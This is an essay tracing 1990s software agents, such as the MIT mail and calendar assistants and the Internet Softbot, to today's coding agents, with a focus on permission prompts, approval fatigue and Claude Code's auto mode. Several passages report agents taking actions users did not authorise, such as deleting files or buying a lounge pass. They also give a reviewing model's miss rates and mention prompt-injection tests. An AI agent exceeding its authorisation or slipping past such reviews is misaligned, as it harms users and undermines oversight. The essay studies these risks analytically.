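# The software agents of the 1990s and what they teach about today's AI agents

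## What software agents were, and where the idea came from

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person with some freedom to choose when and how. In the 1990s researchers in universities and companies built agents to sort mail, schedule meetings, search the internet, compare prices and negotiate purchases. They took their methods from artificial intelligence and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers. Most of these agents never got past the prototype stage. Their builders argued over questions that have returned with agents built on large language models, including how much to hand over to an agent and when it should stop and ask.

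In this literature, delegation means handing a task to an agent together with some of the decisions it involves. Autonomy is how much the agent may do without asking its user. The usual contrast is with direct manipulation, an interface in which the user does everything through visible actions, such as dragging a file into a folder. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a debate in which Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said he had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe successful systems that already existed. He said these systems shared rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and a response on the screen within 100 milliseconds.

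Under direct manipulation, a user with a crowded inbox picks out the old messages and drags them to an archive herself. If she delegates the job to an agent, it has to decide which messages count as old. The agent has more autonomy if it moves them straight away than if it shows her a list first.

### From the architecture machine to Apple's video

The idea is much older than the programs. Alan Kay, who had helped develop the graphical interface at Xerox, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1984 that John McCarthy had conceived of agents in the mid-1950s and that Oliver Selfridge had coined the word a few years later, when both men were at MIT. (A *New York Times* article says the word was coined in the 1960s, according to Goldman's (1994) digest of press coverage in *from the HOTT-list*.) As Kay described it, a person would give the system a goal, and it would carry out the necessary computer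 operations, asking for advice in human terms when it got stuck. He called it a "soft robot" living inside the computer's world.

Nicholas Negroponte came to the subject from architecture. In the 1960s Christopher Alexander had proposed that a computer analyse complex data to find "misfits", design requirements that the architect would then resolve by finding a suitable form. Negroponte's 1970 book *The Architecture Machine* gave the computer a larger role. He imagined systems that would evolve in symbiosis with the designer and the resident, as the essay *Misfits and architecture machines* explains. The website History of Information quotes a preface in which he wrote of mutual training and growth. The personalised agents that researchers built two decades later at the MIT Media Lab, which Negroponte co-founded, rest on a similar premise, that a program can learn one person's habits by working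 alongside them.

Both men went on to argue that people should delegate more to their computers. Kay thought that background processes should handle searches across hundreds of networks, and that for such work "we want to indirectly manage agents, not directly manipulate objects". Negroponte knew how to make a bed but was glad to leave it to someone else, and he felt the same about managing files and filtering mail, which he would hand to "agents I trust". Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, quote both passages and roughly divide the work between direct manipulation for tasks people enjoy and agents for tedious ones.

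Outside the laboratories, the idea spread through *Knowledge Navigator*, an Apple video just over five minutes long. In it, a conversational agent helps a professor check his mail, do research and talk by video with a colleague in Brazil. Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities, describes the video's origins in Dubberly Design Office's *how the knowledge navigator video came about*. Steve Jobs's new company, NeXT, was previewing unreleased products to universities, and many of the people it was courting said that Apple had no vision. Colligan's group had six weeks to produce one for Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, to present in October 1987 at Educom, the main conference on computing in higher education. The audience liked the result, Colligan writes, although it "had nothing to do with our product strategy". The press saw it in January 1988, when Apple repeated the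 talk at the Macworld trade show because its head of products was not ready to give his own.

The film's agent talked mostly for cinematic reasons. Without it, according to Dubberly Design Office (2007), the professor would have been silent and "pointing mysteriously at a screen". The film-makers, who had about $60,000 and one day for shooting, also expected viewers to recognise a conversing computer as science fiction. Dubberly (2024) recalls in *Making Knowledge Navigator* that Apple's flagship machine that year ran at 16 megahertz, held at most 8 megabytes of memory and came without a modem. Many people entered the 1990s picturing an agent as an assistant who chats, and that picture owed a good deal to the needs of a short film.

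Hewlett-Packard made its own film in 1989, Motorola in 1990 and AT&T in 1993, according to mprove's *HCI Vision Videos* (2008). Kay, who advised on the Apple videos, said the main question about them was whether "this is the way we want to use technology", and that it mattered less how likely they were to come true.

Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto thought a human was the wrong model for the ideal computer. In *Ubiquitous Computing and Interface Agents*, his slides for an October 1992 talk, he called the idea "an appealing panacea, and so dangerous" (Weiser 1992). He wanted computers to be more like eyeballs and hands, which people use without being aware of them. In *The World is not a Desktop* he added that keeping even two people working smoothly together takes a lot of time and attention, and that a computer that needs conversation and commands would take the same.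 This is a strong objection to the assistant in Apple's video, but a weaker one to an agent that works out of sight. Etzioni and Weld opened their survey with a line of Weiser's about technologies that disappear, and argued that agents could make the internet disappear by hiding its details. They expected this to matter more than giving the agent a personality.

### 1994: the press and the special issue

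The word "agent" reached the general press at the start of 1994. On 6 January, General Magic's press release *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994) announced agents that would travel through networks to do tasks for their owners, such as sorting correspondence and shopping. Three days later the *New York Times* ran an article on "software valets". Goldman's digest shows that *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Business Week* and several computer magazines had published their own articles by mid-February. *Newsweek* reported that about a dozen companies expected to have agent-based products by the end of the year. Smaller firms were already selling some. BeyondMail answered incoming mail automatically, and Open Sesame! detected repetitive actions on a personal computer and turned them into macros, short recorded programs that repeat the same steps.

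Some of the coverage was critical. Steve Steinberg of *Wired* included agents in a list of over-promoted technologies, and the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the list. He wrote that the concept had last peaked after Apple's video, and he blamed General Magic for reviving it.

In July, Communications of the ACM (1994), the monthly magazine of a leading professional society for computing, published a special issue on intelligent agents. Its fifteen pieces included an introduction by Doug Riecken and his conversation with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wrote about agents that reduce work and information overload, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld about an agent that used the internet on its user's behalf, and Tom Mitchell and colleagues about a personal assistant that learned. Ted Selker described a teaching program, Joseph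 Bates discussed emotion in believable characters, and David Canfield Smith, Allen Cypher and Jim Spohrer presented KidSim, a way to program agents without a programming language. Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied design, discussed how people might interact with agents.

Maes's article stated the case in what became a standard form. Direct manipulation, she wrote, "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events", and it would have to change for untrained people to make good use of computers and networks. A National Academies report on the United States' planned information network later quoted the passage and described its view as one shared by many people in industry and research.

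### What counted as an agent

With characters, tutors and mail programs all in one issue, the word needed a definition, and researchers offered several.

In her 1997 debate with Shneiderman, Maes named four ways in which an agent differs from ordinary software. It is personalised to the individual user's habits, preferences and interests, and it adapts as those interests change. It is also proactive, able to act without waiting for a command, and long-lived, running while the user does other things. Her model was the travel agent, who knows what a client likes and buys a ticket accordingly. She avoided the terms "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent", which she thought brought even more problems.

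Etzioni and Weld started from a similar everyday sense of "agent", someone who acts on your behalf, and sorted software agents by how much of the work the agents took over. They borrowed the image of the internet as a highway. A backseat driver makes suggestions at every turn, as a badly designed program for recommending web links might. A taxi driver takes you to an address, possibly the wrong one, and leaves you there. They described the search engines of the day this way. A concierge does what you ask, so you don't have to make the trip yourself.

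They also collected the attributes that other researchers had proposed:

- autonomy, which covered accepting high-level goals, questioning or refusing requests, choosing actions flexibly, and starting work unprompted
- continuous running over time
- a believable character
- communication with people and other agents
- adaptation to the user and to changes in the environment
- mobility from one machine to another

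No agent at the time had all of these, and researchers disagreed about which mattered most. Etzioni and Weld rated their own system, the Internet Softbot, as highly autonomous but only rudimentary in adapting to its user, so it was barely an agent by Maes's definition. A mail assistant like those Maes built would meet her four conditions but still fall well short of a concierge.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who edited the 1997 collection *Software Agents*, distinguished two kinds of definition that people often confused. Under a descriptive definition, a program is an agent if it has certain attributes, such as those listed above. Under an ascriptive definition, it is an agent if people find it easier to explain its behaviour by attributing wants and beliefs to it than by describing how its code works. The same mail filter can then be an agent to a user who has never seen its rules and an ordinary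 program to the person who wrote them. This partly explains why people had trouble agreeing on what the word meant, but the ascriptive view gives a designer little to build from. The descriptive approach is more useful for questions of control, where the most important attribute is discretion, because limits on a program's choices only matter if it has choices to make.

People kept arguing about the word "agent" after the 1990s. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, Willison (2024) reports finding the video, which features an agent called Phil, while arguing about whether "agents" means anything useful.

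Five strands of work come up most often. Interface agents work alongside the user in an application such as mail or a calendar and learn the user's habits. *Interface agents* (Middleton, 2002) quotes Maes's comparison with a personal assistant who shares the user's work environment. Softbots, short for "software robots", take a goal, then plan and run the computer or network commands needed to reach it. Agent-oriented programming, which Yoav Shoham proposed at Stanford, is a way of writing programs in terms of an agent's beliefs, abilities and commitments. Mobile agents, such as those General Magic designed, move from one machine to another and run where they arrive. Trading agents buy and sell for their owners. In Kasbah, an experimental market at MIT, each user told an agent how to bargain, and the agent negotiated.

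### The setting then, and the agents of today

The internet was small and awkward to use at the time. Etzioni and Weld cite a 1995 estimate that more than 30 million people worldwide had access on any given day. The leading search engines matched keywords against over a million scanned documents, which made it hard to find a reliable florist in Chicago or the fax number of the White House. At least 1,500 American businesses employed people to look up information for clients.

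Maes argued for agents because this setting was changing so fast. Twenty years earlier, she said, files stayed where the user had put them, and nothing on a computer changed unless the user changed it. Now computers were connected to a network that other people altered all the time. The typical user was no longer a professional, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She argued that beyond a certain workload, people have no choice but to delegate.

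The builders had no program with a general understanding of language. Some systems accepted questions in English, but only to match them against files of frequently asked questions. The Softbot took its goals from on-screen forms, which it translated into logic. It could use a service such as a stock-quote server only after a researcher had written a formal model of what that service returned. This approach let agents be precise, but limited them to the services their builders had described.

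A language-model agent avoids much of this. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself it only produces text, so a developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a search engine, a mail account or a command line. The model writes a call to one of the tools in a fixed format. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to choose the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, or when a preset limit or the user stops it. The developer can add a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a call before the program executes it.

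Common standards for these connections arrived quickly. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) dates OpenAI's format for tool calls to June 2023, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol to November 2024, and Google's protocol for messages between agents to April 2025. The Model Context Protocol links models to outside tools and data. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have since produced protocols for agent payments, which suggests that they expect agents to spend money. Research has also grown. In the first five months of 2026, about 807 of every 100,000 computer science publications matched the phrase "agentic AI", up from 273 in 2025. The equivalent share for agent communication languages, one of the main topics carried over from the 1990s, peaked at 44 per 100,000 in 2003. These figures count papers, so they are at best an indirect sign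 of how many people use agents.

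## Learning assistants for mail and calendars: when may an agent act unasked?

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Lab built mail and calendar agents modeled on a secretary, who checks nearly every meeting invitation with the boss at first and, with experience, answers most of them without asking. They gave each agent a numerical rule for when to do nothing, when to make a suggestion and when to act without asking, and they expected users to hand over more work as the agent improved. This expectation was largely a guess, but there is now a lot of data on it, most of it from programmers whose coding agents ask them for permission many times a day.

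### How the agents learned a user's habits

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) starts from the problem that an assistant needs to know a lot about its user, and someone has to supply that knowledge. Users of a system called Oval wrote their own rules for sorting mail, which meant noticing that a rule would help, writing it in an abstract language and updating it as their habits changed. Other researchers entered the knowledge themselves, as with UCEgo, an agent that advised people on using the Unix operating system. This took a huge amount of work, little of which could be reused in the next application, and the agent could not adapt to the individual user.

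Maes and Kozierok had the agent watch the user and imitate her. They expected this to work only if her behaviour was repetitive and differed from other people's. Without repetition the agent would have nothing to learn, and if everyone behaved alike, a programmer might do better to write one set of rules for everyone.

Their method, memory-based learning, keeps individual past cases instead of deriving rules from them. Each time the user does something, the agent stores the situation and the action she took. It describes the situation using features that the programmers chose in advance. For a mail message, these include the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line and whether she has already replied. The calendar agent in Kozierok and Maes's *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992) used 32 features, covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's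 schedule for that day and week.

When a new invitation arrives, the agent measares the distance between it and every stored case. For each feature, it multiplies the distance between the old and new values by a weight, then it adds up the results. Two values are close if they have usually led to the same action, so two colleagues' names are close if the user treats their messages the same way. A feature gets a large weight if its current value has predicted the user's actions well. If the user files everything from one mailing list in the same folder, the sender gets a large weight for a message from that list, and a much smaller one for a message from someone she answers unpredictably.

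The agent takes the five closest cases and gives a score to each action that occurs among them, based on how close the cases with that action are. It predicts the action with the highest score, and then computes how confident it is in the prediction. Reconstructed from the definitions in the two papers, the formula is:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases among the five. d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for all other actions, except that n₂ is always at least 1. Only cases within a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12, count towards n₁ and n₂. The expression in brackets compares the support for the predicted action with the support for all others. The last fraction lowers the confidence when few of the five cases are close enough to count.

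For example, a student might invite a professor to a meeting on Thursday afternoon. Of the five nearest past invitations, the professor accepted three, at distances 2, 4 and 5, and asked for a different time once, at distance 6. The fifth, at distance 14, is too far to count. The agent predicts that she will accept, with d₁ = 2, n₁ = 3, d₂ = 6 and n₂ = 1. Its confidence is (1 − (2/3) ÷ 6) × 4/5, or about 0.71. If she had also asked for a different time in the case at distance 5, there would be two cases for each response, and the confidence would be (1 − (2/2) ÷ (5/2)) × 4/5, or 0.48.

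If the other actions have stronger support, the formula gives a negative number, which the agent treats as zero. (Both papers print the inequality for this case backwards, apparently by mistake.) A confidence of 0.71 helps only someone who has seen how earlier predictions at that level turned out, because it is not a probability and does not mean that the agent will be right 71% of the time.

The agent also learned in other ways. When the calendar agent got a prediction wrong, it explained which past cases it had relied on and asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or a topic. If the professor accepted an invitation that the agent had predicted she would decline, and gave the organiser's importance as the reason, the agent raised its rating of the organiser. She could also train the mail agent with a made-up example, by creating a message with only the sender filled in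 and dragging it to a folder. To keep up with changing habits, the agent deleted its oldest cases once its memory was full.

The calendar agents used the same predictions to negotiate with each other. To schedule a group meeting, the organiser's agent asked the other agents when their users were free, then asked them to rate the possible times. Each agent rated a time by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for it. The organiser's agent multiplied each person's rating by that person's importance, which the other participants' agents supplied, and chose the time with the highest total. A student's preferences would usually count for less than a director's, without anyone having to specify this.

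### Two thresholds, and the case for gradual trust

The agent compares its confidence in a predicted action with two thresholds. If its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action, and the user can accept it or do something else. If its confidence is also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it takes the action without asking and records it in a report that the user can read later. If its confidence is below both thresholds, it shows its prediction only if the user asks.

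The user sets both numbers herself, separately for each kind of action. Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. In the example above, suppose the professor's thresholds for accepting a meeting are 0.3 and 0.6. The agent would accept the student's invitation at a confidence of 0.71, and would only suggest accepting it at 0.48. If she sets the do-it threshold for declining at 0.95, the agent will almost never turn anyone down without asking her. She could add other conditions, such as letting the agent act alone only when the meeting is at least some number of days away. (Eric Horvitz of Microsoft later calculated such thresholds from the expected costs and benefits of acting.)

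The case for starting slowly was that users needed time to trust an agent. Ben Shneiderman had objected that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave its user feeling that she had lost control, and Maes and Kozierok agreed that giving someone such an agent from the start was probably a bad idea. An agent that learns gradually lets her work out how it makes decisions. It can also explain itself without technical vocabulary, by pointing to earlier situations she remembers. She can delegate nothing until she is satisfied with its predictions, and then hand over one kind of action at a time.

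To help users set the do-it threshold, the confidence above which the agent acts unasked, Kozierok and Maes planned to show them a graph of the agent's past predictions, with the confidence of each one and whether it was right. The confidence is not a probability, so users can't tell from the number alone how often the agent is right, but the graph would show them. A user who saw that almost every wrong prediction fell below 0.5 could set the threshold safely above that.

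The early tests used simulated users. Kozierok and Maes invented a small research group, with a professor, her director and six students, and gave each person regular commitments and preferred meeting times, mostly based on real people. Then they wrote several months' worth of meeting requests and the responses each person would give, and ran seven agents on them. All seven came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. One agent, whose user was especially complicated, reached this point within about 50 invitations. Twice, the agents also found a meeting time that the whole group could accept.

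These simulations show that the method can learn a pattern when there is one. They could not test whether delegation would grow as Maes and Kozierok hoped, because a simulated user neither comes to trust an agent nor tires of answering it. Maes and Kozierok also expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning, and they had begun trying the calendar agent in their own office.

### CAP: five years of real calendars

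Results from real users were less tidy. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a calendar assistant, later known as CAP. An early version used two competing methods, a decision tree and a neural network, to predict a meeting's location, duration and day of the week. Maes and Kozierok thought their own approach could make better predictions because it kept the details of individual cases. They also pointed out that their agent estimated how good each suggestion was.

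Mitchell and colleagues described about five user-years of experience with CAP in the 1994 special issue on agents. In results from two professors, CAP's learned predictions were right 47% of the time on average, compared with 24% for default values, but more than half were still wrong.

Some of the rules CAP learned were much more accurate than its average. One was right 95% of the time, though it covered only 33% of meetings. For one user, keeping only the more reliable predictions raised accuracy from 52% to 79% but cut coverage from 99% to 32%. Out of 100 meetings, CAP would go from about 51 right predictions and 48 wrong ones to about 25 right and 7 wrong, leaving the other 68 meetings to the user.

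A do-it threshold involves the same trade-off: it sharply reduces mistakes but leaves most of the work to the person who wanted to hand it off. Even with the stricter selection, about one prediction in five was wrong. That error rate is acceptable if the professor checks each suggestion before it takes effect, but it becomes a nuisance if the agent has already written to her colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that CAP was not accurate enough to negotiate all of a user's meetings by itself.

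The MIT agents' results look better than CAP's, but the two are hard to compare. The MIT agents mostly chose among a few responses, such as accepting, declining or asking for another time. CAP had to predict the place, length or day of a meeting, which allowed many more wrong answers. It was also used by real users.

### What people do with permission prompts

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asked for approval before doing either. The MIT calendar agent decided whether to ask based on its confidence, whereas Claude Code asked based on the type of action, however routine the command. Its users therefore had to approve many actions they would never have objected to.

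Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the closest thing to a test of Maes and Kozierok's prediction. It looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks something or the user stops it.

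Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is close to what Maes and Kozierok hoped for. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

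There are other explanations, some of which the researchers raise. Manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may come from people switching to the setting they wanted all along. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the agent from the start, and if so, the curve partly reflects differences between people.

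The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of vigilance, because users interrupt agents for several reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is more like the tell-me threshold, because the agent's own uncertainty prompts the question. But the user can't adjust it with a number, and the researchers warn that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

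Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in the year, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests that people do read when there is something worth deciding, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

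Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Independent researchers have found the same fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which is likely an underestimate because people were describing themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another said that under a three-hour deadline they would read nothing and ship whatever worked.

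This carelessness has limits, roughly where Maes and Kozierok would have put them. People apply something like a separate threshold to each kind of action, even when the software doesn't offer one. Over three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator access.

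The prompts are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The MIT agent's explanations referred to the user's own past decisions, so she could at least understand them.

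### Auto mode: a second model takes over the approvals

Anthropic responded by having another language model do most of the approving. In auto mode, file searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a reviewing model, which looks at the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision. The reviewer first makes a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything that check flagged.

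The reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a narrower question than whether it would help. A user who asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) has not clearly authorised it to delete the ones on a remote server. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. This assumes someone is there to answer. The same assumption caused trouble for the builders of Electric Elves, a group of office agents from around 2000.

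In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully.

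In August Anthropic compared auto mode with people who were not especially careful. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

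Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The study looks like a reasonable test of habitual clicking, and the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain otherwise. But the testers were working on other people's code, where a mistake would not have affected them, so 13.6% may well be too low for a programmer protecting her own work.

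A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026, before the default changed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm.

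There is less outside evidence on auto mode. In a pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In April, before the August results, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed far more harmful actions when requests were deliberately vague about their scope.

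In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. Willison points out that 11% of dangerous commands still get through, but worries more about prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent takes for an instruction. Anthropic had commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any reviewer could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions in a malicious software package.

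Still, the switch to automated review was quick. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Trust or habit?

People do hand over more to agents as they gain experience, as Maes and Kozierok expected, but it is less clear that they do so because they have learned what the agent can be trusted with. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable, which is roughly the gradual trust the MIT researchers described. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too,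 but about 95% of them approved a dangerous command that was visible on the screen.

The MIT design separated supervision from delegation, which a permission prompt combines. The user supervised the agent by watching its suggestions and delegated to it by changing a threshold, ideally after looking at a record of its mistakes. Someone who has stopped reading permission prompts has also delegated, but without deciding to, and her delegation covers dangerous actions as well as harmless ones.

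Letting people set thresholds may not be enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a modern version of the idea on 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a reviewing model referred to them, including those 7. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

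The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for people who decided everything case by case and 54% for those with a reviewing model. Only the difference between the rules group and the case-by-case group was statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. This was a short simulation with small groups, and Yan added extra participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Even so, it suggests that many people don't want to settle such questions in advance, which is what a do-it threshold requires.

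The 60% in Yan's case-by-case group is also far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, about things like bank transactions and private messages. When prompts are few and easy to understand, human review probably works much better than the Anthropic result alone suggests.

Learning from approvals can also mislead an agent if the user stops reading its suggestions. The calendar agent added a case to its memory when the user approved a suggestion, so unread approvals would make it more confident about actions she had never considered, until its confidence passed the do-it threshold and it stopped asking. The MIT agents had some protection against this because they learned largely from what people did themselves, and filing a message or declining a meeting usually takes more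 thought than clicking "yes".

The idea of learning a user's permissions has since come back. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. The aim was to find out what influences their permission decisions and eventually to automate those decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that software should not treat them as lasting preferences. A learning agent could give more weight to refusals, or to approvals the user had clearly taken time over, but it would need some way to tell these from habitual responses.

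Auto mode avoids that problem by not learning from the individual user's habits, but it also removes the gradual start. A new Claude Code user now begins with an agent that acts without asking in most cases, and Anthropic has set the threshold. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Showing people fewer prompts may not make them pay more attention to each one. In Yan's experiment, people who saw all 18 prompts rejected a larger share of the unrequested actions they were shown than either of the groups that saw only 10 or 11.

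## The Internet Softbot and the first rules against harmful side effects

The MIT mail and calendar agents imitated their users, so they mostly did things a user had already done. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld built the Internet Softbot to work out for itself how to carry out a request, even one that nobody had made before. Such an agent can also reach its goal in a way the user would have forbidden if she had thought of it. In 1994 Weld and Etzioni proposed formal rules to stop a planner from doing this. Their example was an agent that deletes someone's files to free up disk space, and incidents like this are now fairly common in the news.

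### Turning a request into a plan

The Softbot grew out of Rodney, an agent for the Unix operating system. Rodney planned with models of Unix commands. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal had written more than forty of these models by the time they described the work in *Building Softbots for UNIX*. Each model listed what had to be true before the command could run and what effects the command had. Some effects changed the world, such as renaming a file, while others only gave the agent information, such as the names of the files in a directory. Rodney treated each fact as true, false or unknown, because no agent could know the name of every file on every machine it could reach.

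Keeping the two kinds of effect apart prevented the planner from changing a fact it had only been asked to find out. Suppose the user asks Rodney to find the file named "core-dump". A planner that only has to make the statement "this file is named core-dump" true could rename her paper, paper.tex, to core-dump. If she then deletes core-dump, she loses the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore marked some goals as "find-out", meaning roughly that the agent had to learn the fact without changing it. They also had a "hands-off" goal, which barred the planner from changing a given condition.

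The Softbot extended this approach to the internet. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, follow one request from start to finish: "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). In plain words, the logical goal that the Softbot derives from the user's form is:

for every file d: if d is a memo, its subject is "budget", and it does not contain the word "draft", then d has been delivered to person 341

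Person 341 is the Mitchell the Softbot has chosen. The goal specifies the end result but not the method. The planner looks for a command that would deliver a memo, then treats whatever that command requires as a new goal. It keeps working backwards in this way until it reaches conditions that are already true.

To email someone, for example, the Softbot needs an address. A service called netfind could look one up, but according to its model it needed the person's city or institution first. If the Softbot wanted the address of the researcher David McAllester and didn't know where he worked, it would search bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, take the institution from the report, and give that to netfind. If a step failed because some machine was down, the planner backed up and tried another way. Nobody had to write a script for each combination of services. (Researchers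 still wrote the models by hand, though the same group's later shopping agent, ShopBot, learned to read online stores for itself.)

### When to search and when to ask

Before it could send anything, the Softbot had to find out which Mitchell the user meant. Its records might already include one Mitchell at CMU. Many AI and database systems would have concluded that there were no others, because they made the closed-world assumption that anything missing from their records is false. The Softbot's records of people on the internet were bound to be very incomplete, so Etzioni and Weld did not let it make this assumption. It ran a Unix command, finger, that listed all the Mitchells at CMU, and asked the user to choose if there were several. It also recorded that the list was complete, so it could safely rely on it the next time.

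Etzioni and Weld decided against having the Softbot ask for a full name whenever the user gave only a surname, because a surname is often enough. If the request had named someone called Satyanarayanan, asking which one would be "gratuitous and annoying". But if the user had left out CMU, the Softbot might have searched the entire internet for Mitchells. It therefore estimated how much work a search would take before starting, and if it would take a lot, it asked for Mitchell's workplace, city or field of interest. Etzioni and Weld found that partly specified goals worked best in practice, because they spared the user endless questions and kept the search small.

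They described this as balancing the effort of finding information against the nuisance of asking for it. They left out the harm a wrong answer could do, although sending confidential memos to the wrong Mitchell would be much worse than a slow search or an unnecessary question. This omission matters more when the agent has to guess than when a command like finger gives a definite answer.

### Two rules for a planner

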